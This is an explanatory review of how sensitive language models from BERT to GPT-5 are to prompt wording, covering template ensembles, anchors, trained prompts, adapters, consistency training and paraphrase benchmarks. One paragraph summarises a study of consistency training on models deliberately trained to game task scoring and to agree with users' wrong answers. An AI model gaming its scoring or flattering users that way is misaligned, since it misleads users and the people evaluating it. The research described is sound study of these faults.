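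Liu and colleagues compared two groups of templates. The definitional group has three templates, including "A(n) x is a type of [MASK]", and the "such as" group has six, including "[MASK], especially x" and "x and other [MASK]". The table gives each score as a percentage, first without anchors and then with them. The P@10 columns combine all the templates in a group. The last two columns count a word only if the right category is in BERT's top ten for every template in the group.

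| Dataset | Definitional, P@10 | "Such as", P@10 | Definitional, every template | "Such as", every template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 42.4 → 47.2 | 53.9 → 53.2 | 21.9 → 31.7 | 26.8 → 31.7 |
| DIAG (the 576 nouns) | 66.8 → 67.2 | 66.1 → 62.7 | 42.5 → 49.0 | 32.8 → 39.9 |
| CLSB | 67.5 → 70.5 | 68.2 → 67.7 | 44.7 → 53.8 | 45.8 → 52.5 |
| SHWARTZ | 12.8 → 13.6 | 15.2 → 14.9 | 4.6 → 8.3 | 2.6 → 4.7 |
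| EVAL | 46.7 → 43.3 | 39.5 → 38.1 | 23.7 → 28.3 | 10.2 → 13.3 |
| LEDS | 60.1 → 64.3 | 60.5 → 61.6 | 34.3 → 42.2 | 29.0 → 36.1 |

Anchors raised P@10 for definitional templates on five of the six datasets, by up to 4.8 points, but lowered it for "such as" templates on every dataset except LEDS. "Such as" already signals that a category is wanted, so an anchor may add less information.

Liu and colleagues describe the gain for definitional templates as consistent, but P@10 fell by 3.4 points on EVAL, which has many abstract and ambiguous words. They found that anchors often do harm by pushing BERT towards the wrong sense of a word. "Fan", for example, can mean a person or an appliance.

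In the last two columns, anchors increased the share of words that BERT got right with every template on all six datasets and for both groups, even where P@10 fell. Part of this increase may come from averaging, since each anchored template has five copies and each plain template has one. Repeating the test with five unrelated words in place of the anchors would show how much.

### Rare and abstract words

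Anchors helped most with words that BERT predicts poorly, and they significantly improved the definitional templates for rare target words. Without anchors, BERT's top answers for "gannet", a seabird, were "computer", "net" and "network". With the anchors "seal", "dolphin", "herr", "whale" and "penguin", the top answers were "bird", "fish" and "dolphin". Only one of the five anchors is a bird, so an anchor can help by indicating the general topic even when it belongs to another category.

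Liu and colleagues pooled all six datasets for this analysis, and almost three quarters of the word pairs come from SHWARTZ. That dataset contains many names of people and cities, so the result may be weaker evidence about rare common nouns like "gannet".

The study of abstract words used human concreteness ratings for about 40,000 English words. Anchored definitional templates did much better than plain ones when the category was abstract. Without an anchor, BERT answered "thrill", "fear" and "rush" for "excitement", which are related feelings or sensations. With anchors such as "surprise" or "anxiety", it gave the category "emotion". This gain is consistent with the drop on EVAL, because an anchor can make an abstract category easier to find and still lead the model to the wrong sense of an ambiguous word.

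### Singular and plural again

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison of singular and plural prompts on the 576 nouns, with the nine category names as the only candidates. The table shows the percentage of nouns that BERT put in the right category.

| Template | Singular | Plural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A(n) x is a(n) [MASK]" / "x are [MASK]" | 70.8 | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| The same, with anchors | 73.8 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
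| "[MASK] such as a(n) x" / "[MASK] such as x" | 47.6 | 64.6 | 42.7 |
| The same, with anchors | 59.2 | 73.3 | 55.6 |

With "such as", BERT did 17 points better in the plural than in the singular, so its earlier trouble with plurals was specific to the template rather than a general weakness with plural nouns. BERT probably did better with the plural here because "birds such as robins" is more natural English than "birds such as a robin".

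But with plain "such as" prompts, BERT still got only 42.7% right in both forms. This is about the same as its score with "is a" and "are", and as the 43.8% that word2vec got without a prompt sentence. With anchors, BERT beat word2vec by at least 11 points.

When BERT could choose from its whole vocabulary, the share of nouns with the right category in the top ten for both forms fell from 4.5% to 2.3% after anchors were added to the "is a" and "are" pair. Even with an anchor, an adjective fits after "are". With "such as", where only a noun fits, the share rose from 46.0% to 51.6%. Anchors can thus improve the order of the categories, but they cannot make up for a template that allows another kind of word.

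### What these remedies repair

Picking the best template raises the score but doesn't make the model more consistent, since BERT still prefers "Intel" when asked who developed DirectX. Reporting only the best template's score can also hide this inconsistency.

Combining templates raises the score further and should also make it more stable, because one bad template has less influence. Jiang and colleagues did not measure stability. A simple test would be to split the templates at random into two halves, build an ensemble from each, and count how often the two give the same answer. An ensemble's score shows what a user can retrieve with all the templates, while an average of scores over templates and names shows how well the model does with a typical template.

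Anchors come closest to making BERT consistent, since with them it gets more words right under every wording. Their effect on the score is small and depends on the template. The gain in consistency applies only to the longer prompts and does not make BERT more reliable on the plain ones.

### What a benchmark report should contain

A report should give every template's score, along with the average and the spread. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, do much of this for a test of 60 factual relations with three templates each. BERT-large scored 19.9% ± 0.5 and RoBERTa-large 21.5% ± 0.8. The paper describes the number after the ± as a standard deviation in the text but as a standard error in the table's caption. With three templates, the standard deviation is 1.7 times as large as the standard error, so a report should specify which one it uses.

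Averages can also hide large effects on single relations. In BEAR, changing "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]" cut BERT-base's accuracy on that relation by about 80%. Too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain such a drop.

The confidence interval should include the effect of wording. Ordinary intervals cover only the variation between test items, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows in simulations that they miss the true value more often as the number of items grows. Leaving out smaller terms, the variance of a score is roughly

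σ²(items) / N + σ²(wording) / V

for N items and V templates. Suppose BERT-large gets 40% of 1,000 facts right for one relation. The ordinary 95% interval is about ±3 points. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 8.75 points, the average for BERT-large on LAMA, the interval for one template is about ±17 points, and testing 10,000 facts would hardly change it. Using five templates would reduce it to about ±8.

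The spread is sometimes smaller. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of wording for each benchmark.

Whether to emphasise the best or the average score depends on the purpose. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend the best template's score for someone building an application with a fixed prompt, and the average for developers presenting a new model. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, one version of the generative model Falcon scored 74% with its best prompt and 17% on average. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score,

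best × (1 − (best − average))

which is 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32, for Falcon. The combined score is convenient for ranking models, but a reader needs the two original numbers to see why a model ranks low.

Researchers who select or weight templates should report the final score on facts they did not use for this. In its official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls using the same items for tuning and final testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The network's members include the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, plus a handful for first experiments. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. For factual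 tests, researchers should also report the score averaged over distinct answers.

The report should also say who wrote the templates and who checked their meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues had a language model write thousands of paraphrased instructions, and human checkers accepted 90% of them on one benchmark and 84% on another. Removing the rejected paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of models. Checking matters more when researchers measure consistency, because a paraphrase that changes the meaning can make a model's correct behaviour look like a contradiction.

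Finally, accuracy and consistency need separate figures, because a single score can hide that a model is better on one and worse on the other. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the version of BERT-large trained on whole words was more accurate than the standard one but gave the same answer to fewer pairs of prompts, 15.2% compared with 17.1%. It was also less overconfident. The average gap between the probability it gave its top answer and how often that answer was right was 10.0 points, compared with 20.5 for the standard version.

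## Training the prompt or the model

A program can search for a prompt that makes BERT give the gold answers, even if no person would write that prompt, or it can train the model to give the same answer to paraphrases of a prompt. Both methods raise scores, but some of the increase comes from the facts used in training rather than from what BERT already knew.

### Searching for trigger words

The method in *AutoPrompt* builds each prompt from the subject, a few "trigger" tokens and the blank. All prompts for a relation share the same triggers, which start out as mask symbols. The program then improves them one at a time:

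1. On a batch of training facts, it computes the gradient of the gold answer's log probability with respect to one trigger's vector. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to that vector would raise the probability fastest.
2. It scores every token w in the vocabulary by how far its vector points in that direction: score(w) = w · ∇ log P(gold answer | prompt).
3. It tries each of the highest-scoring tokens on a second batch of facts and keeps the best one.

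The third step is needed because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in LAMA's test set.

The resulting prompts are rarely sentences. One prompt for an athlete's position consists of the athlete's name, "played colors skier ↔ defensive" and the blank. BERT-base's accuracy on that relation was 0.5% with the handwritten template and 41.7% with this prompt.

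### Learning vectors in place of words

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, drop the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. Since BERT works on vectors, a program can supply ones that match no word. Their method, OptiPrompt, learns a few such vectors v₁ to vₘ for each relation by minimising

L = −(1/|D|) × Σ log P(o | s, v₁, …, vₘ)

where the sum runs over the training facts D, each with a subject s and a gold answer o. BERT itself stays fixed. The vectors can start from random values or from the words of the handwritten template.

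The table shows BERT-base's P@1 on LAMA in percent. The last column covers only facts that are hard to guess from names.

| Prompt | All facts | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Hard to guess from names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | 31.1 | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 21.8 |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt, five vectors | 47.6 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
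| OptiPrompt, starting from the template | 48.6 | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 38.4 |

Both methods beat the 39.6% that Jiang and colleagues got by combining readable templates, but they do worse than the handwritten template on the one-to-one relations, which link countries and other regions with their capitals. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that those few are hard for the search to find. Also, no answer in these relations is common enough to be worth guessing.

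### Learning the answers instead of finding them

Prompts had an advantage over probing classifiers because they added no learned parameters. OptiPrompt loses this advantage because it learns five vectors of 768 numbers each, or 3,840 parameters per relation. AutoPrompt adds much less, since five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry at most about 74 bits of information. That is far too little to store hundreds of facts but plenty to favour one common answer.

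The prompt for athletes' positions, for example, makes BERT answer "midfielder" for more than 95% of athletes. This happens even though the program could not use proper nouns or gold answers as triggers. For the positions people hold in public life, the triggers "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" produce "bishop" every time.

Readable templates can have the same fault. Adding "a" to "x has the position of y" raised the share of "bishop" predictions from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the gold answers are "bishop".

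Zhong and colleagues first tested how well LAMA's answers can be predicted from the training facts alone, using two simple methods with no language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts was right on 17.3% of LAMA. A naive Bayes classifier, which also learns which words in a subject's name go with which answers, reached 24.6%. It could learn, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name usually belongs to FIFA.

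They then trained prompts on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. Such a network contains no facts, so any correct answer must come from the prompt's training. OptiPrompt still got 16.6% right, averaged over the 41 relations, and nearly all of this (15.9 points) came from the most common answers. On the relation between people and their native languages, it scored 60.1% by answering "French".

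AutoPrompt got nothing right in this test, but the midfielder prompt shows that its search can still find a common answer when it uses the real BERT. The random network is harder to steer with five tokens.

### How much of the gain survives

Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts rather than subtracting 16.6% from OptiPrompt's score, because BERT may also store some of the facts that can be guessed with a trained prompt. A fact is easy if the naive Bayes classifier predicts it correctly, or if BERT does when either its word vectors or all its parameters are reset to random values before training on the same facts.

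| Prompt | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All facts (34,039) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Best readable template | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

OptiPrompt beats the handwritten template by 17.5 points on all facts but by only about half that, 8.7 points, on the hard ones. AutoPrompt's lead shrinks to about a fifth, from 11.1 points to 2.4. On athletes' positions, AutoPrompt gets all the easy facts right and none of the hard ones.

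Some of OptiPrompt's remaining gain looks like better retrieval. For example, BERT predicted that William Lyon Mackenzie King worked in "Canada" with the handwritten template, "Montreal" with AutoPrompt and "Ottawa", the gold answer, with OptiPrompt.

But almost 40% of the gain on hard facts comes from three of the 41 relations (religion, continent and citizenship), where the handwritten templates got at most 3% of the hard facts right. The citizenship template, "x is y citizen", calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian", while the gold answer is "Norway". With "x is a citizen of y", BERT gets 31.9% of the hard citizenship facts right, compared with 39.0% for OptiPrompt. So some of the gain from training comes from repairing mistakes that a person could have fixed by rewriting the template.

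The split is also imperfect. BERT gets 41.5% of the easy facts right with an untrained template, so many of those correct answers may reflect real knowledge. Some of the hard facts may be guessable by an untried method.

### Prompts that fit one model

A trained prompt can also depend heavily on the model used to find it. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, moved AutoPrompt's prompts between 15 models. Prompts trained on BERT-base scored 50.1% on BERT-base, 47.0% on BERT-large and 32.3% on RoBERTa-base, compared with 39.6% for prompts trained on RoBERTa-base itself. Using one model to propose tokens and a second to choose among them gave prompts that worked better across models, but only for some pairs of models.

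Training each model's prompts separately creates a different problem for rankings. With handwritten templates, BERT-base scored 34.8% and GPT-2 XL scored 17.0%. With OptiPrompt, they scored 48.3% and 47.8%. The handwritten templates put GPT-2 at a disadvantage because it saw only the words before the blank. But training also teaches both models the same common answers, which brings their scores closer together. The near tie is therefore weak evidence that the two models know the same number of facts.

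Training a prompt does not remove prompt sensitivity either. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens of BERT-base's trained prompts, accuracy fell to 23% of its original level. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) also found AutoPrompt highly sensitive to shuffled and deleted tokens when the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. A trained prompt is still one particular wording, so it does not help someone who types an ordinary question.

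### Adapting whatever the user writes

*P-Adapters* (Newman, Choubey and Rajani, 2021) introduces a small network between BERT's word vectors and its first processing layer. The network, called a P-Adapter, adjusts the vectors of any prompt before passing them on, while BERT stays fixed. Training uses many wordings of each fact and rewards the gold answer every time, which indirectly encourages the same answer for all of them.

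The simplest version, Rewrite, replaces all the vectors in the prompt. The Prefix version keeps them and adds nine new ones in front. For comparison, Newman and colleagues built a system that uses a classifier to identify the relation, then replaces the user's wording with a single prompt trained for that relation. They also tested an ideal version that always receives the correct relation.

They had about 81 templates per relation and trained on half of them. The table gives BERT-base's results on new facts, in percent, with an open candidate set. In the "even answers" columns, every answer within a relation is equally common.

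| Method | P@1, training templates | P@1, new templates | P@1, even answers | Consistency, training templates | Consistency, new templates | Consistency, even answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 15.7 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Rewrite | 25.8 | 24.7 | 7.8 | 47.6 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| Prefix | 42.5 | 41.5 | 19.3 | 65.6 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| Classifier and one prompt | 48.8 | 41.8 | 23.7 | 94.7 | 65.8 | 91.6 |
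| Correct relation supplied | 49.6 | 49.6 | 23.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The scores without an adapter are far below BERT's results on ParaRel, because the candidate set is open and many of the templates were collected automatically. For the capital of Iraq, some of these prompts made BERT answer "She", "It" or a closing bracket. Part of the improvement with an adapter therefore comes just from BERT giving the right kind of answer.

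With the Prefix adapter, accuracy and consistency hardly drop on new templates, so it has learned more than a list of wordings. Its accuracy falls by more than half when all answers are equally common, but it still gets almost three times as many facts right as BERT alone, a gain that favouring common answers cannot explain. On prompts with typing errors, the adapter raises accuracy from 9.2% to 32.6% and consistency from 6.8% to 45.2%.

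The Rewrite adapter makes BERT almost five times as consistent when the answers are evenly distributed, but less than one percentage point more accurate. Keeping the subject's original vectors raised accuracy by 13% in a follow-up test, so the adapter had probably been damaging information about the subject.

The system in the last row of the table is perfectly consistent by design, since every wording becomes the same prompt before it reaches BERT, but fewer than a quarter of its answers are right when all answers are equally common. Replacing the user's words can also remove useful variation. When asked which language the film director Guy Maddin speaks, the classifier system answered "French" for every wording, while the Prefix adapter correctly answered "English" for 89.3% of them.

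### Training BERT to agree with itself

Elazar and colleagues change BERT itself by continuing its training with an extra loss that grows when paraphrases lead to different predictions. The loss compares the whole probability distributions over a relation's candidate answers. Requiring identical top answers would be the most direct goal, but the top answer changes in sudden jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

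Let Qₙ be the distribution that BERT produces with template n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from one distribution to another is

KL(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) = Σ Qₙ(y) × log(Qₙ(y) / Qₘ(y)), summed over the candidates y

It is zero if the two are identical, but it depends on which comes first, so the consistency loss adds both directions for every pair of templates:

L_c = Σ over pairs n < m of [KL(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ)]

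The total loss is L = λ × L_c + L_MLM, where L_MLM is BERT's usual loss for predicting masked words and λ sets the weight of L_c relative to L_MLM.

This loss only approximates agreement between top answers. In an invented example with two candidates, Paris and London, suppose one template gives them 60% and 40% and the other gives 40% and 60%. The top answers differ, and the loss is 0.16. If one template instead gives 90% and 10% and the other gives 60% and 40%, both top answers are Paris, but the loss is 0.54. Training can therefore work on reducing the loss for pairs that already agree.

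Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on only three relations: original language, named after and original television network. They used three more to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 25. The table gives the averages in percent. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer with every template.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
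| With both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Without the consistency loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Without the masked-word loss | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |
| Most common object | 24.4 | 100 | 24.4 |

Consistency rose by 5.8 points and strict accuracy by 5.9 on relations that were not in the training data. The consistency loss was responsible for only part of these gains, because ordinary masked-word training on the templates of the three relations produced 2.7 of the 5.8 points and 3.6 of the 5.9. The more consistent BERT also did no better than the original when Elazar and colleagues trained both to answer questions about a passage, even when the questions were paraphrased.

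Without the masked-word loss, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell below that of always naming the most common object. Consistency alone is a poor goal because the consistency loss does not reward correct answers, so a model can reduce it by making its predictions depend less on the prompt.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) saw the same failure in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, where they trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions about X-rays. With a consistency loss alone, the model answered "Yes" to everything. With an added loss for wrong answers, training reduced the share of paraphrases that reversed the model's answer from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same (84.2% before and 82.3% after).

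Consistency training can also strengthen a specific fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency-training methods to generative models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced attempts to game a task's scoring, but they reduced agreement with a user's wrong answer in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove faults that vary with the prompt's wording and may reinforce stable ones.

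### Measuring a model or changing it

Someone who needs a question-answering system can judge a trained prompt, an adapter or a retrained model by how well it answers new questions, regardless of whether the answers come from BERT's pretraining text or from the later training. A researcher who wants to know what BERT learned in pretraining has to distinguish between those two sources.

A score obtained with a trained prompt depends on BERT, the prompt and the facts used in training. Cao and colleagues leave such prompts out of their causal diagram because training adds parameters and further unknown links between the model and the test. The score can still be informative if researchers run the same training on a random network and report the hard facts separately. Even then, it shows what researchers can extract from BERT with a trained prompt, which may differ from how BERT handles ordinary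 sentences. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports fairly deep differences in how models process machine-generated and human-written prompts.

Continued training produces a new model, so the 64.0% consistency applies to that model and the original BERT-base is still at 58.2%. Training on three relations did not supply the facts of the other 25, yet the new model could retrieve more of those facts with all of the templates. The original model therefore probably contained many of them already but could not retrieve them under every wording.

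Inferring what training changed depends on testing the same model with the same prompts before and after. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that, in newer models, low sensitivity after training does not by itself show what the training changed.

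## Whether larger and generative models are less sensitive to wording

BERT-large has about 340 million parameters and was trained to fill in masked words. Many later models are hundreds of times larger, and most were trained to predict the next word instead. Hagström and colleagues tested several such models on ParaRel*, using the same facts and templates as for BERT.

### Size and retrieval on the same test

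The models include Atlas, which retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before answering, and LLaMA, a family of generative models from Meta. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Consistency | Accuracy, LAMA template | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.34 | 60 | 48 | 29 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 | 68 | 70 | 39 |
| LLaMA-33B | 33 | 70 | 75 | 42 |
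| LLaMA-65B | 65 | 71 | 75 | 43 |
| Atlas-base, no retrieval | 0.33 | 60 | 41 | 24 |
| Atlas-base | 0.33 | 74 | 80 | 42 |
| Atlas-large | 0.88 | 77 | 81 | 47 |

LLaMA-65B is much more accurate than BERT-large, but its consistency is only 11 points higher. Increasing LLaMA's size from 7 to 65 billion parameters raised consistency by four points, one of which came from the last doubling.

The templates for each relation include LAMA's, so dividing the last column by the accuracy gives roughly the share of correct answers that stay correct under every rewording. This share is 60% for BERT-large and 57% for LLaMA-65B. LLaMA-65B gives many more correct answers, but about the same proportion of them become wrong when the wording changes. The additional facts may be rarer and harder to retrieve, which would hide some improvement in robustness.

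Retrieval helped more than size, raising Atlas-base from 60% to 74%, above a LLaMA model with almost 200 times as many parameters. Atlas was not trained to work without retrieved passages, but T5-base, the model it was built from, scored 59%, so the comparison seems fair. Hagström and colleagues also altered the passages and found that their relevance and consistency across wordings both affected the answers. Retrieval makes the whole system more reliable, but the improvement is little evidence of what the model itself has learned.

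Unidiomatic templates such as "died at Edinburgh" lowered consistency by a similar amount in all the models, so some of LLaMA's inconsistency also comes from faults in the test.

### A newer masked model

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested ModernBERT, a redesigned successor to BERT from 2024, on BEAR's 60 relations, with five templates for each. They wrote out a full sentence for every candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and picked the sentence with the highest score. For masked models, the score comes from masking the tokens in turn and adding up their log probabilities, so answers can have several tokens.

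Their main question was whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With one template, confidence is the probability of the top candidate after a softmax. With five templates, it is

C = (1/5) × Σ cᵢ, summed over the templates that produced the final answer

where cᵢ is the confidence with template i. Suppose three templates give "Afghanistan" with 80% confidence and two give "Iran". The confidence in "Afghanistan" is then 3 × 0.8 / 5, or 48%. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

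| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | Gap, one template | Gap, five templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | masked | 19.3 | 45.2 | 19.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.1 | 44.1 | 14.4 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | 22.0 | 40.0 | 11.6 |
| OPT-350m | generative | 19.0 | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| OPT-6.7b | generative | 42.8 | 15.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | generative | 62.2 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

Combining the five templates shrinks the gap by 28 points for ModernBERT, which suggests that its answers often differ between templates, as BERT's do. If all five gave the same answer, combining them would hardly change the model's confidence. The limit of one token per answer cannot be the cause here. But Kissling and colleagues do not report how often the templates agree, so these results cannot show whether ModernBERT is more consistent than BERT.

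OPT-350m is about as large and as accurate as BERT-large but much less overconfident. Kissling and colleagues think this difference comes mainly from the scoring rather than from a benefit of next-word training, because masked models never learned to assign a probability to a whole sentence.

### Questions with free-form answers

A generative model that answers a question in its own words has no blank to fill, so it can use as many tokens as it needs and choose its own article. If the fill-in-the-blank format had caused most of BERT's inconsistency, a generative model tested this way should show little of it.

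Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. A filter removed those that shared too many words with the original, then GPT-4.1-mini and one other model each checked that the meaning was the same. Human judgements matched the automatic checks for 97% of pairs from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, and 98% from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each tested model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling could not change the answers.

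The last column of the table shows the share of originally correct answers that flipped, meaning that "correct" was no longer the most common grade across the wordings. All figures are percentages.

| Test and model | Original wording | Every paraphrase | At least one paraphrase | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 41.5 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8 | 7.6 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
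| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 16.6 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 11.3 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 69.0 | 13.2 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 56.6 | 40.2 | 72.2 | 11.2 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 70.6 | 48.9 | 82.0 | 7.5 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 5.8 |

GPT-4.1 is the most stable of these models, but even its SimpleQA score ranges from 25.0% when it must answer every paraphrase of a question correctly to 49.2% when one correct answer is enough. Average scores don't show most of this variation. On TruthfulQA, the grade of a small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, changed for 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so it scored 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority vote over the wordings.

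The figures don't measure quite the same thing as ParaRel's consistency, because Faghih and colleagues grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two different wrong answers therefore count as agreement, and a model can lose a correct answer by declining to give one. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, and "not attempted" was its most common grade across the wordings for 65.6% of them, so some of its flips are between answering and declining. GPT-4.1-mini declined only 4.4% but still lost about one correct answer in six.

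### Does one success mean the model knew the answer?

At least one paraphrase produced the right answer for 20.4% of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in their original wording, and for 44.8% of such questions on TruthfulQA. Because a free-form answer is unlikely to be right by chance, Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have knowledge they cannot reliably retrieve.

This argument is stronger for free-form answers than for BERT's short candidate lists. It is weaker for TruthfulQA, where avoiding a popular mistake may be enough, and for any question with only a few plausible answers. Each extra paraphrase also gives the model another chance to guess, as with BERT's templates.

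Faghih and colleagues tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase each question before answering it. The share of correct answers on SimpleQA rose for six of seven models. But GPT-3.5's rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, so the main change was that it guessed more often. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers, which is better evidence of improved retrieval, though the gain is small.

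### Size, reasoning and harder paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues also compared six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were more stable on average across the four benchmarks, and so were models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Reasoning made grades less sensitive to wording on TruthfulQA but more sensitive on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade on 15.0% of questions for the 32-billion version without reasoning and on 20.5% with it. The 8- and 14-billion versions also became less stable. On TruthfulQA, reasoning lowered this rate from 13.7% to 9.5% for the 32-billion version. Reasoning may help a model detect a misconception, but it cannot supply an obscure name or date that the model never learned.

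Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, made the test harder by training a small model to write paraphrases that cause wrong answers. They rewarded the model when a paraphrase made Qwen2.5-3B answer incorrectly, provided that another model judged the meaning unchanged. The table gives the percentage of each model's originally correct answers to simple factual questions that were no longer correct after paraphrasing.

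| Model | With one paraphrase | With at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 26.0 |

GPT-5 is far more stable than the others. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, since a Qwen2.5 model ten times larger than another lost only about five points less with a single paraphrase. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did no better than Llama-3.1-8B with one paraphrase but did better with five.

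These paraphrases are deliberately difficult, so ordinary rewording should cause fewer failures. Mistakes by the judge also matter more for a stable model. If the judge wrongly accepts even a few paraphrases that change the question, some of GPT-5's failures could be correct answers to a different question.

For word meaning, the evidence on larger models is more limited, but Cao and colleagues found that the choice of template affected Llama-3-70B as well as BERT.

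### Detecting what a model does not know

A changed answer could mean that the model lacks the fact or failed to retrieve it. A reliable method for detecting missing knowledge would help distinguish the two. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who tested BERT-large with GPT-4 paraphrases.) One method uses the probability of the model's answer, another trains a classifier on its internal vectors, and a third adds "none of the above" to the options. The other three ask the model how confident it is, whether its answer is correct, or whether it needs more information.

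Small edits to multiple-choice questions changed which ones a method flagged as unknown. With Llama-3.1-8B, only 46% of the questions that the probability method flagged before or after typos were added were flagged both times. But the method flagged few questions in total, and its verdict stayed the same on 94% of all questions.

Adding a worked example had a larger effect on the method that asks whether the model needs more information. Of the questions this method flagged with or without the example, only 5% were flagged both times. Different methods also disagreed with each other, and on one set of common-sense questions, two of them agreed about Mistral-7B's knowledge only 7% of the time. A larger model did not always help, since some methods were less consistent on a 70-billion-parameter Llama than on versions with 1 or 3 billion. None of these methods can yet serve as an independent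 check on whether a model failed a prompt because it lacked the knowledge.

The stability of an answer may help indicate whether it is correct. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put neutral sentences before a question, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about a singer's 2019 EP. Across 16 models on SimpleQA, stability under these added sentences ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 82% of the time, compared with about 77% for stability under paraphrase. Unstable answers are therefore more likely to be wrong, as they were for BERT on ParaRel, but many stable answers are wrong too.

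### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, without letting the model write an answer. This can go wrong when one template labels the options with letters, another uses numbers and a third asks for a full sentence. A standard word-matching score can also penalize correct free-form answers, giving "Fifty years" only half marks when the gold answer is "50 years".

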